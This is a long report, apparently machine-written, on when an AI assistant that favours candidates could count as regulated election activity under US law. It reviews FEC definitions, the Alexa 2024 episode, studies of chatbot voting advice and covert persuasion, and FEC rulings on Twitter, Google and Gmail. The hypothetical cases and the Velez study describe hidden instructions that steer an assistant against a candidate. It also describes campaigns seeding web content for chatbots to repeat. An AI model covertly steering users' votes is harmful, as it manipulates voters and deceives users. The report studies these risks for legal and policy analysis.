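# When an AI assistant that steers voters counts as regulated election activity

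## What does election law regulate, and how could an AI assistant fall under it?

Campaign finance law governs the money, goods and services that people and organisations put into elections. The main federal statute in the United States is the Federal Election Campaign Act. Congress passed it in the early 1970s and, as Whitaker recounts in *Campaign Finance Law* (2023), rewrote much of it in 1974 after the Watergate scandal. The rewrite also created the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator. The FEC has six seats, needs four votes to act and lost its quorum in 2025.

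Congress wrote election law with cheques, leaflets and television spots in mind. Unlike those, a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Alexa lets anyone ask in private which candidate is better. In this report, an assistant steers voters if its answers systematically favour one candidate or party, whether or not anyone intended it. A campaign would pay for such help, and election law already limits, bans or requires disclosure of many kinds of help.

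The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) found no federal statute or regulation that specifically addressed AI in political campaigns, and described a debate mostly about deepfakes (fabricated audio or video). In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules on AI. It confirmed only that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority applies to AI-made messages. Federal election law therefore covers an assistant's answers only if they fall under its general definitions.

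### What the rules are for

American courts accept two reasons for regulating campaign money. One is to prevent corruption, narrowly defined as exchanging money for an official act. The other is to inform voters, who can judge a message better if they know who paid for it.

The Supreme Court built the framework in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) on a distinction between giving and spending. On Whitaker's account, the Court reasoned that a large gift to a candidate can buy a favour, while a cap on gifts restrains the donor's own speech very little. Spending on one's own message gives the candidate no money, so it is much less likely to buy a favour, and a cap on it directly reduces how much a person can say. Courts have therefore mostly upheld limits on contributions and struck down limits on independent spending. In June 2026 the Court went further and struck down the caps on what parties spend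 in coordination with their own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), it repeated that preventing corruption or its appearance is the only interest that can justify limits. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, notes that other restrictions on coordinated spending remain.

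Lawmakers have three tools, the bluntest of which is a limit or outright ban. Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per election on what an individual could give a federal candidate in the 2025–2026 cycle. Corporations, labour unions, federal contractors and foreign nationals may not give anything, although corporations and unions can set up separate committees that collect voluntary donations. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* gives the example of a family grocery store, whose owners may not write a campaign cheque from the business account if they have incorporated the store. The firms behind the best-known assistants are corporations, so they too are barred from contributing to federal candidates.

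Disclosure is the second tool. Campaigns, parties and many outside spenders must report to the FEC the money they take in and spend. The third is the "Paid for by" label on the message, which American lawyers call a disclaimer. Courts accept these two tools more readily than limits. The *Buckley* summary on Justia lists informing the electorate as one of the interests behind disclosure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) explains that the Court later upheld labels partly because they don't prevent anyone from speaking.

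### The terms, with a printer and a tractor dealer

The regulation in the eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* defines a contribution as money or anything of value that someone gives "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". A $100 cheque to a candidate is a clear example.

An in-kind contribution consists of goods or services. If a printer gives a campaign leaflets that would normally cost $2,000, the printer has contributed $2,000. If the printer charges the campaign $500, the contribution is $1,500. The FEC's *Types of contributions* values services such as advertising and consulting at the going commercial rate. In-kind gifts can be hard to spot. The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, describes firms that lend out their telephones in the evening, or claim to have a surplus of computers and sell them to a party at a very low price.

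An expenditure is money or anything else of value that someone spends to influence an election. A campaign that rents a hall for a rally makes an expenditure.

Express advocacy means words that call for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, such as "Smith for Congress" on a bumper sticker. A message without such a slogan also qualifies if a reasonable person could read it, taken as a whole, only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate. "Smith knows more about irrigation than anyone in the state" probably wouldn't qualify on its own, because a reasonable person could read it as praise without a call to elect Smith.

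An independent expenditure is spending on express advocacy that the spender has not coordinated with a candidate or party. For example, a tractor dealership makes one if it buys a newspaper page reading "Vote for Smith" without discussing it with Smith's campaign. Corporations have been allowed to make unlimited independent expenditures since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, but the dealership must label the page and may have to report the cost.

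Coordination changes the result. Suppose the dealer rings the campaign first, and the campaign manager asks for the Sunday edition and a bigger photograph. The page now counts as a gift to Smith, and a corporation may not make one. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* lays out a test with three parts, all of which a message must meet:

- Payment: somebody other than the campaign pays for at least part of it.
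- Content: the message meets one of five standards. Express advocacy is one, and republishing a campaign's own material is another. A message that merely names a House or Senate candidate, in that candidate's district or state within 90 days of the election, can also be enough.
- Conduct: the payer and the campaign have had contact of a listed kind, such as a request from the campaign, its involvement in decisions about the message, or a substantial discussion of its plans. They need not have reached an agreement.

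Four of the five content standards apply only to a "public communication", which includes broadcasting, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other general political advertising. Internet messages are excluded unless someone has paid to place or promote them on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. A payer does not meet most of the conduct standards merely by using publicly available material, including the candidate's website, but this safe harbour does not cover a message made at the campaign's request. The test applies only to messages. A more general rule treats other spending in cooperation with a campaign, or at its suggestion, as an in-kind contribution.

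Finally, an electioneering communication is a broadcast, cable or satellite message that names a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, and that at least 50,000 people in the relevant district or state can receive. It doesn't have to tell people how to vote. Suppose that three weeks before election day, a water company buys radio time across a state to say that Senator Smith raised everyone's bills and that listeners should call her office. This ad is an electioneering communication, though it wouldn't be if it ran in a newspaper or on a website. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, the company must say on air who is responsible for the ad, and must file a report once it spends more than $10,000 on such messages in a year.

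### Four questions behind the definitions

These terms overlap, but a lawyer applying any of them must establish who acted, for what purpose, through what medium, and with what link to a campaign.

| | Who acted? | For what purpose? | Through what medium? | With what link to a campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Any person; some, including corporations, may not make one | To influence a federal election | Any | The campaign receives the benefit |
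| Independent expenditure | Anyone outside the candidate's own committee, except foreign nationals | Express advocacy | Any | None |
| Coordinated communication | Someone other than the campaign | Judged by the message's content | Broadcasting or another public communication | Contact of a listed kind |
| Electioneering communication | Individuals, companies, unions and other groups | None needed; naming the candidate near the election is enough | Broadcast, cable or satellite only | None needed; contact can make it an in-kind contribution |

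Election laws in other countries apply different tests. Britain's rules for outside campaigners depend on what people could reasonably think a message was intended to do, and the European Union's rules on political advertising emphasize who is behind a message and whether it is designed to sway a vote. Regulators must still establish much the same facts. Each is awkward to determine for an assistant, because the "speaker" is a product, its maker may have had no purpose at all, the medium is a private conversation, and a link to a campaign, if there is one, would not show in the answer.

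### How an assistant comes to favour someone

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, and the text's tone towards a politician can carry over into the model's answers. Next, people rate sample answers, and the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score well, which brings in the raters' tastes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a paper on geopolitical bias, traces that bias to the later training, while *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces bias in reward models to the original text. The two findings are compatible because developers usually build reward models from models already trained on such text.

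The remaining routes operate after training. The company can add hidden instructions to the start of every conversation. Many assistants search the web before they answer and repeat whatever they find. An assistant can also decline to discuss one candidate while answering questions about the other, as Amazon's Alexa did in 2024 when users asked for reasons to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

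### Five cases

The cases below involve a hypothetical US Senate race between Marta Quill and Owen Drabek, in a state where many voters use an AI assistant called Lantern. In each case, Lantern's answers help Quill. A voter might read the same paragraph in several of the cases, and the only difference would be how Lantern came to write it.

1. Skew nobody planned. Lantern describes Quill through her achievements and Drabek through his controversies, because the articles in its training data ran that way. Nobody at the company chose this or has noticed it.
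2. A recommendation the user asked for. A voter tells Lantern that she cares most about rents and bus services, and asks whom to vote for. Lantern compares the two platforms and answers "Quill".
3. Deliberate tuning by the company alone. Lantern's chief executive wants Drabek to lose and has engineers add a hidden instruction to bring up his lawsuits whenever a user mentions him. Quill's campaign knows nothing about it.
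4. Deliberate tuning together with a campaign. Quill's campaign manager asks the chief executive for help and sends over a list of talking points, which the engineers build into Lantern's instructions. No money changes hands.
5. Influence a campaign pays for. Quill's campaign pays Lantern's maker to name her first when users ask about housing, or it pays a consultant to fill the web with pages about her for Lantern to find and repeat. With the consultant's pages, Lantern's maker receives nothing and may not know.

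A market already exists around Case 2. CampSight is a tool from the progressive group Run for Something Action. Its home page, *Control your campaign's AI narrative*, shows a sample voter, a self-described liberal worried about affordability, who asks a chatbot whom to back for governor of Minnesota. CampSight puts questions like this to the main chatbots every day and tells campaigns what to publish to change the answers.

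That service belongs to the second half of Case 5, the seeding of web content, which has real examples. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots offered only basic facts about him. He put a question-and-answer page on his campaign site, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policy goals, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight and who has a tool to promote, claimed in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over such answers. Lloyd's experience is only one anecdote, and answers about a famous senator would be harder to change than answers about a little-known candidate, for whom a single new page can make up much of what there is to retrieve.

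A Texas firm called Visigent drew up a larger plan for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, proposing hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots to pick up. According to *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (尧, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report, the firm would also buy placements on websites that AI models already cite, then track the chatbots' answers and keep revising the material until the answers matched the candidate's platform. Firms in this trade charge from a few hundred dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands with consulting and media buying. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters did not establish that Minogue's campaign adopted the plan. Lloyd and Minogue were both seeking state office, so their spending falls under state law; the federal Act's definitions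 cover only races for president, vice president and Congress.

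## Do AI assistants favour candidates, and do they change votes?

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa treated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris unequally two months before the 2024 presidential election. In a video that spread on X on 3 September, a woman asked Alexa why she should vote for Trump, and it replied that it could not promote a specific candidate. When she asked the same question about Harris, it listed reasons, calling her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments".

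Reporters soon reproduced the result. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* reports that the Echo Dot and Echo Pop refused to answer for Trump but answered for Harris, while the Echo Show gave muddled replies about election dates for both. The television station KGW tested several devices itself and confirmed the difference.

Amazon called the answers "an error that was quickly fixed". The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), which draws on internal documents, traces them to Info LLM, software that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* relies on an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to staff of the House Judiciary Committee. According to the source, Amazon had written manual overrides (fixed refusals) for questions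 about Trump and Joe Biden, but not for questions about Harris, who entered the race on 21 July, because so few people asked about her. From that day until 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times. Together, the reports indicate that the new software generated the Harris answers and no override stopped them.

Those counts also show that the answer could have done only limited damage. About five people a day nationwide asked the Harris question, so hardly anyone heard the pro-Harris answer before the video. Most of the millions who saw it afterwards encountered it as a scandal.

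Senator Lindsey Graham (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon's chief executive the next day that the answers suggested its technology was "interfering in the election in favor of one political candidate". He demanded an explanation but cited no campaign finance law. Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship* reports that Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, also wrote to the company. No FEC complaint about the answers appears to have become public, though the agency keeps complaints confidential while they are open. The FEC's *MUR #8316* (a Matter Under Review, or numbered enforcement case), from the same period, names Amazon's political action committee but concerns contributions to Representative Terri Sewell's campaign. The FEC dismissed it by four votes to none.

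Graham's word "interfering" combines three claims: that the answers differed, that the difference changed votes, and that somebody intended it to. Election law treats these claims separately. Purpose matters for a contribution but not for an electioneering communication. None of the federal definitions requires a message to have changed any votes, just as a $100 cheque is a contribution even if the candidate wastes it. Evidence about votes matters more to lawmakers deciding whether assistants need new rules.

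The Alexa record is evidence only that the answers differed. Amazon deliberately blocked questions about Trump and Biden, but according to the source, it did so to keep Alexa out of politics.

### How many voters ask

Far more people now ask assistants such questions. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That would be roughly a fifth of all adults, but States United's *AI and Elections* puts the share at about four in ten. Both figures cover searches of every kind, so they don't show how many people ask about candidates.

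Several voters interviewed by NPR used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, or to build tables comparing candidates for governor. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. In the Senate race, it listed several of Shelley Moore Capito's positions on immigration and much less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, who had published less. An assistant can easily give a fuller account of an incumbent just because the challenger has published less.

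Some voters want AI to tell them which candidates match their views (Case 2, the recommendation a user asks for). David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave an AI system an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates came closest to his own views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

People rarely ask AI assistants for voting recommendations. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026 and found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. About 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, included a request for a voting recommendation. An earlier analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found that about half a percent of US conversations were about politics and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. In states with primaries in May, the political share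 rose by about 20%.

However, the share of conversations about voting understates the share of people who ask about it. Someone who uses an assistant every day for recipes and spreadsheets may ask about the ballot only once, and that conversation could affect their vote. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's.

### Skew in voting advice

The largest test in this section, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), used a survey of people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, along with how much each voter cared about each issue. Gemini had to name the party each voter should choose.

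They compared its choices with those of a simple formula that works much like a conventional voting advice website. For each of three issues, the formula takes the distance between the voter's position and experts' estimate of the party's position on an 11-point scale, then multiplies it by the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. If a voter is at 9 on immigration, a party is at 7, and she gives the issue the maximum importance, the party's penalty is 2 × 5 = 10. The formula picks the party with the lowest total penalty.

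Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of these voters. The formula recommended it to about 19%, and 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with about 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, so Gemini's recommendation was usually on the same side of politics as the formula's but for a different party.

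Following the same advice would have given just over half of the voters a better match and about 12% a worse one. Just over a third had already voted for the party Gemini named. The average gain was 7.84 penalty points, roughly what a voter would gain from choosing a party 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most.

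The score overstates these gains because it counts only three issues. People also vote on competence, personalities and a party's other positions, and an adviser that ignores these will do well on a score that ignores them too. The AfD result is harder to dismiss, since Gemini and the formula used the same three issues. Still, the party the formula picks is not necessarily the one a voter should support. Gemini may have placed the Christian Democrats nearer the centre on immigration than the experts did, or its training data may have included more about the AfD, which gets a great deal of coverage. Either could explain the result without anyone at Google favouring the party.

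The test also involved no conversations with voters, because Atkinson and Saproza uploaded the survey to Gemini in files of 20 people each. They list each person's actual vote among the columns they kept in those files, but write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini could see the votes, its agreement with them means little.

The Dutch data protection authority reported a comparable problem in October 2025, shortly before a general election. It tested four chatbots with invented voter profiles and compared them with established voting advice websites. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They rarely put smaller parties first, even for profiles built from those parties' own positions. Since the chatbots favoured parties on both the right and the left, this looks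 more like a bias towards prominent parties than a political preference. In Brazil, a project called Boca de IA has also audited chatbots' answers about candidates.

Wrong answers are a separate problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI's higher figure, a 90% failure rate on elections, combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, and can't show whether any candidate benefited.

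### Chatbots told to persuade

Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots can change voters' minds by instructing them to persuade. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues published the main experiments on candidates in *Nature* in December 2025, as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. American participants rated their preference between Harris and Trump on a 100-point scale, talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again.

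PsyPost reports an American shift of nearly four points. Rand, who worked on the study, told Scientific American it was "a couple of percentage points". He did not consider that huge, but it was substantially more than he would expect from a campaign video. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. That ordering would make sense if people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. Many participants were still persuaded a month later.

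A point on this scale is not a percentage point of the vote, because someone whose warmth towards Harris rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

These chatbots seem to persuade mostly through the quantity of information they supply. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on a companion paper in *Science*, which found that the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims and also the most false ones. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worry that the false claims are unevenly distributed, because a model has better information on some subjects than others. A company could therefore tell its model to argue honestly for either side and still get more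 false claims for one of them.

Later work has found that chatbots can change behaviour as well as attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots urged people to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to give money to the organisation behind it. However, signing a petition takes a few seconds in the same sitting, while people vote in private, days or weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that matched participants live with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive, but the humans had to type every message during the conversation, which put them at a real disadvantage because the AI persuades through the volume of what it writes.

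### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers recruited the participants. A company that wanted to sway voters with a biased assistant would have to wait for users to bring up politics, or have the assistant raise the subject and risk annoying them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much an assistant that steers users changes their political views. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of using it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. One group kept the unmodified assistant for eight more weeks. A second group got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone)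 whenever the subject would come up naturally. A third group had the unmodified assistant and then, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

In an earlier side test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a balanced account and others a favourable one. The table shows the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views are spread.

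| What the assistant did | Who brought up the topic | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Slipped in arguments on basic income for eight weeks | The assistant, when it found an opening | 0.034 |
| Argued openly about basic income once | The researchers | 0.36 |
| Gave a favourable account of social media instead of a balanced one | Participants, for pay | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later |

In a ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the single open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

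The main obstacle was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked it because it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money, and after five of the eight weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The assistant still raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. Even those who did changed their views little. The relevant sentences totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

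This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing an electorate by dropping hints into chats about other things. Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views. But their result is weaker evidence about a voter who asks for help with her ballot, because she raises the subject herself and may have no view on a race such as county commissioner. The social media test is closer to her situation, because participants raised the topic and the only difference was whether the answer was slanted. The shift in that test was five times as large as the shift from hidden hints.

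How much this could matter depends on how many people ask. If 2% of a million voters in the hypothetical race between Quill and Drabek asked Lantern about it, and a slanted answer won over one in twenty of them, Quill would gain 1,000 votes. The margin would move by 2,000 if all of those voters would otherwise have chosen Drabek. These percentages are invented to give a sense of scale, and a shift of this size would decide only a very close contest.

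Velez and colleagues used a hidden instruction to steer their models. They did not retrain the models to be more persuasive or feed them slanted sources, and they accept that either method might work better. The choice of model also matters. They cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google and xAI.

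Warning users about bias makes a chatbot somewhat less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

None of these experiments measures how an assistant's ordinary answers affect votes. Velez and colleagues used the unmodified assistant as their baseline, so any skew it already had was present in every group and cancelled out. The evidence that chatbots change minds therefore applies to deliberate tuning, as in Cases 3 and 4. For unplanned skew, as in Case 1, there is good evidence that outputs differ but no evidence here that this changes votes.

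### Did anyone mean it?

The companies' published policies suggest that they do not intend to favour any candidate. Before the 2024 election, OpenAI wrote that it had told ChatGPT not to express political preferences or recommend candidates, even when users explicitly asked. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party anyway when pressed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), as quoted by NPR, commits the company to monitoring its models for bias so that answers stay "politically neutral". Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether Claude searches the web when it needs current facts, but that test has little to do with fairness between candidates. A company that secretly favoured a candidate would publish much the same promises, so these policies are only weak evidence.

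In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. This is the nearest public example of an assistant pushing a political line, though it involved no candidate. It shows that one person with access can redirect an assistant used by millions, and that users quickly notice when it is done crudely.

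Neither the German and Dutch results nor the Alexa affair shows that anyone set out to help a candidate. Tests of this kind cannot show intent, because a careless engineer and a partisan one may build assistants that give the same answers. Outsiders learned why Alexa had favoured Harris only because The Washington Post obtained internal documents and a congressional committee received a briefing.

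## What has the US regulator decided about search engines, feeds and spam filters?

The FEC appears never to have ruled on an AI assistant's answers, but it has ruled many times on complaints that a technology company used a free product to help a candidate. When Republicans complained about Gmail in 2022, Joe Biden's campaign replied that the FEC had already settled the matter, and listed 18 earlier case numbers involving Twitter, Facebook and Google.

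The complaints rest on much the same argument. Corporations may not give federal candidates anything of value. A company that hides an embarrassing story about a candidate, or diverts an opponent's emails, is doing work that a campaign would pay for, so on this argument it has made an illegal in-kind contribution. The FEC has repeatedly rejected the argument because it accepted that the companies acted for business reasons. Under its commercial-purpose rule, something a company does for genuine business reasons is not a contribution, even if a candidate benefits.

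Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC. The company replies in writing, and the FEC's lawyers recommend an outcome. The commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, and the agency can investigate only if at least four of them vote yes. The FEC investigated none of the complaints below, so it decided each one from the complaint, the replies and public information.

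### Twitter and the Hunter Biden stories

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published three articles about emails from a laptop that allegedly belonged to Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from posting links to the articles, though they could still discuss the story. Anyone who had already posted a link had to delete it before tweeting again. The FEC decided the three resulting complaints together, as MURs 7821, 7827 and 7868.

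The Republican National Committee (RNC) filed the first of them within two days. It argued that Twitter was working as Biden's media operative and that Biden would gladly have paid for the service. As evidence of a political purpose, it cited Twitter's feud with Donald Trump, its executives' political donations and a policy director who had left to join Biden's transition team. It added that Twitter kept changing its explanation and that it had done nothing to stop people sharing a New York Times story about Trump's leaked tax returns.

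The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) explains why the commissioners sided with Twitter. Twitter's bans on distributing hacked material and private information dated from March 2019, long before the articles. It earned most of its money from advertising and had warned investors that it could suffer if people trusted its content less, so it had a commercial reason for the bans. It also had grounds for applying them. Its head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, swore that federal agencies had told the company to expect "hack-and-leak" operations before the election, and that there were rumours of one involving Hunter Biden.

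The FEC considered only what Twitter believed at the time, and did not decide whether anyone had hacked the laptop. The Post's images also showed email addresses and phone numbers, so Twitter could have blocked the links under its privacy rule alone. The New York Times had described Trump's tax returns without reproducing them, which broke neither rule.

All six commissioners voted in Twitter's favor on 10 August 2021, but Commissioner Sean Cooksey was not persuaded that its motive was commercial. In a separate *Statement of Reasons*, he wrote that the record did not establish whether Twitter was applying a neutral policy or using its platform to support a candidate. He thought this made no difference because he regarded Twitter as a publisher protected by the press exemption.

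One of the complaints over the Post articles also objected to the labels that Twitter had put on Trump's tweets about election fraud. The FEC found that the labels were neither electioneering communications nor coordinated with Biden's campaign. The complaint also objected that Twitter's search box had once failed to suggest prominent Republican accounts, and that Twitter had marked a link to an election lawsuit in Georgia as unsafe. Twitter called both mistakes and said it had quickly fixed them. The FEC accepted that they were "inadvertent technological errors rather than intentional determinations".

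That passage is the part of these decisions closest to Case 1, where nobody planned the skew. Amazon made almost the same defence when it described Alexa's answers about Kamala Harris as "an error that was quickly fixed", and on this precedent it would probably have succeeded.

The same complaint alleged that Twitter had suppressed a video interview with a former business associate of Hunter Biden. The video was popular but never appeared on Twitter's list of trending topics. Twitter denied interfering but did not explain why the video did not trend. The FEC noted this but still ruled for Twitter, because the complaint offered only a theory that such a popular video should have trended.

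After Twitter blocked the links, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote on 16 October 2020 that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong", as Reason reported, and the company changed its policy. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and released internal documents, Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *FEC Needs To Reopen Twitter Probe* (2022) that the company had misled the FEC or even lied to it.

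Even if he is wrong about the documents, the case shows a weakness in the procedure. The FEC got its information about Twitter's motives from Twitter itself. A complainant needs evidence of a political purpose to get an investigation, but the best evidence is usually inside the company, and only an investigation is likely to uncover it. An outsider who suspected that Lantern's chief executive had ordered a hidden instruction against Drabek (Case 3) would have the same problem.

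### Google Search and YouTube

MUR 7870 is the closest precedent for an assistant's answers, because it concerns a product that selects what to show people in response to their queries. Tony McDonald filed the complaint in January 2021, alleging that Google had altered its algorithms to suppress conservative podcasts, channels and videos, judged the credibility of news sources in a way that helped Biden, and coordinated all this with Biden's campaign.

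His evidence was thin. It included an undercover video from the activist group Project Veritas, in which a Google executive reportedly talked about preventing "the next Trump situation", and a CNBC article about internal discussions of how Google identified credible news sources. To show coordination, the complaint relied on a report that at least eight employees of Facebook, Amazon, Google and Apple sat on a Biden policy committee. The campaign replied that the committee was a volunteer group with nearly 700 members.

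In its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022), the FEC called the allegations vague and speculative. It could not tell what the executive had meant by a "Trump situation", and did not think the remark was enough to show a company-wide mission to influence the election. It found nothing to suggest that Google had departed from its normal way of updating its algorithms. It also found plausible Google's explanation that it filters for commercial reasons, because people prefer a search engine that keeps out deceptive and offensive material, and their use of it brings in advertising revenue.

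Some of Google's defence would be harder for an assistant's developer to use. Google said that, with very narrow exceptions, it does not manually intervene in particular search results, and that other organisations write the fact checks it displays, which it "does not create, endorse, or influence". It also employs people to rate its results, but said it uses their ratings only to evaluate its algorithms. An assistant, however, writes its own answers, and its developer usually trains it on raters' preferences.

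The commissioners first voted 4–2 for Google, with Cooksey and Trey Trainor dissenting. They then agreed unanimously to reconsider, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2022), the official record of the votes. Trainor switched sides, and the final vote was 5–1. The same sequence of votes appears in the FEC's *MUR #7841*, another complaint that Twitter had helped Biden.

The decision is limited because McDonald's complaint did not systematically compare what Google showed people about Biden and Trump. The FEC therefore did not have to decide what would follow if somebody proved that the results favoured one of them.

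### Gmail's spam filter

The RNC and the two Republican committees that support congressional candidates brought much better evidence in MUR 7991. Their complaint relied on an experiment by Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University. The researchers opened 102 email accounts, split equally between Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for emails from Biden, Trump, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. From July to November 2020, they recorded which emails were marked as spam.

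In some accounts they left every email unopened. Gmail sent 67.6% of the Republican emails in these accounts to spam, but only 8.2% of the Democratic ones. In other accounts they acted as users might, to see whether the filter would learn from them. Reading every email made no significant difference, but moving emails between folders did, as the Gmail figures in the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023) show:

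| What the researchers did with the emails | Republican emails sent to spam | Democratic emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left them all unopened | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox | 5.34% | 0% |

In the unopened accounts, Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic emails to spam and 75.4% of Republican ones, the opposite of Gmail's skew. Yahoo also sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam, by 14.2 percentage points on the most natural reading of the FEC's summary. If a skewed filter counted as a contribution, Google would have contributed to Democrats and Microsoft to Republicans.

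The experiment could not show why the filters behaved this way. The researchers did not control how many emails each campaign sent or how often other people had marked those emails as spam. They wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the companies had deliberately created the biases to influence voters. Google pointed out that the researchers had not examined whether senders had authenticated their emails, which its filter takes into account, and that each test of user behaviour used only four Gmail accounts.

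These are good reasons to doubt that Google meant to hurt Republicans, but they are much weaker evidence that the gap wasn't real. A filter that learns from users could easily penalise a party whose campaigns send more unwanted email, and the party would lose donations whether or not Google intended it.

The FEC did not need to decide whether the experiment was sound. It wrote that a benefit to a candidate is "not dispositive" as long as the company acted for a genuine commercial reason. Google's reason was to keep Gmail's users by protecting them from spam and fraud. The experiment showed "only a correlation" between a campaign's party and the chance that its emails landed in spam, which did not justify an investigation. The commissioners agreed 6–0 in January 2023, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*.

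The FEC also observed that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why its filter treated the parties differently, but Google still won because it had explained why Gmail has a spam filter. If an AI company likewise only has to explain why its assistant exists, it will always have an answer, because every assistant on the market has some commercial purpose. It may not have an answer if it has to explain a particular choice, such as a hidden instruction to mention Drabek's lawsuits.

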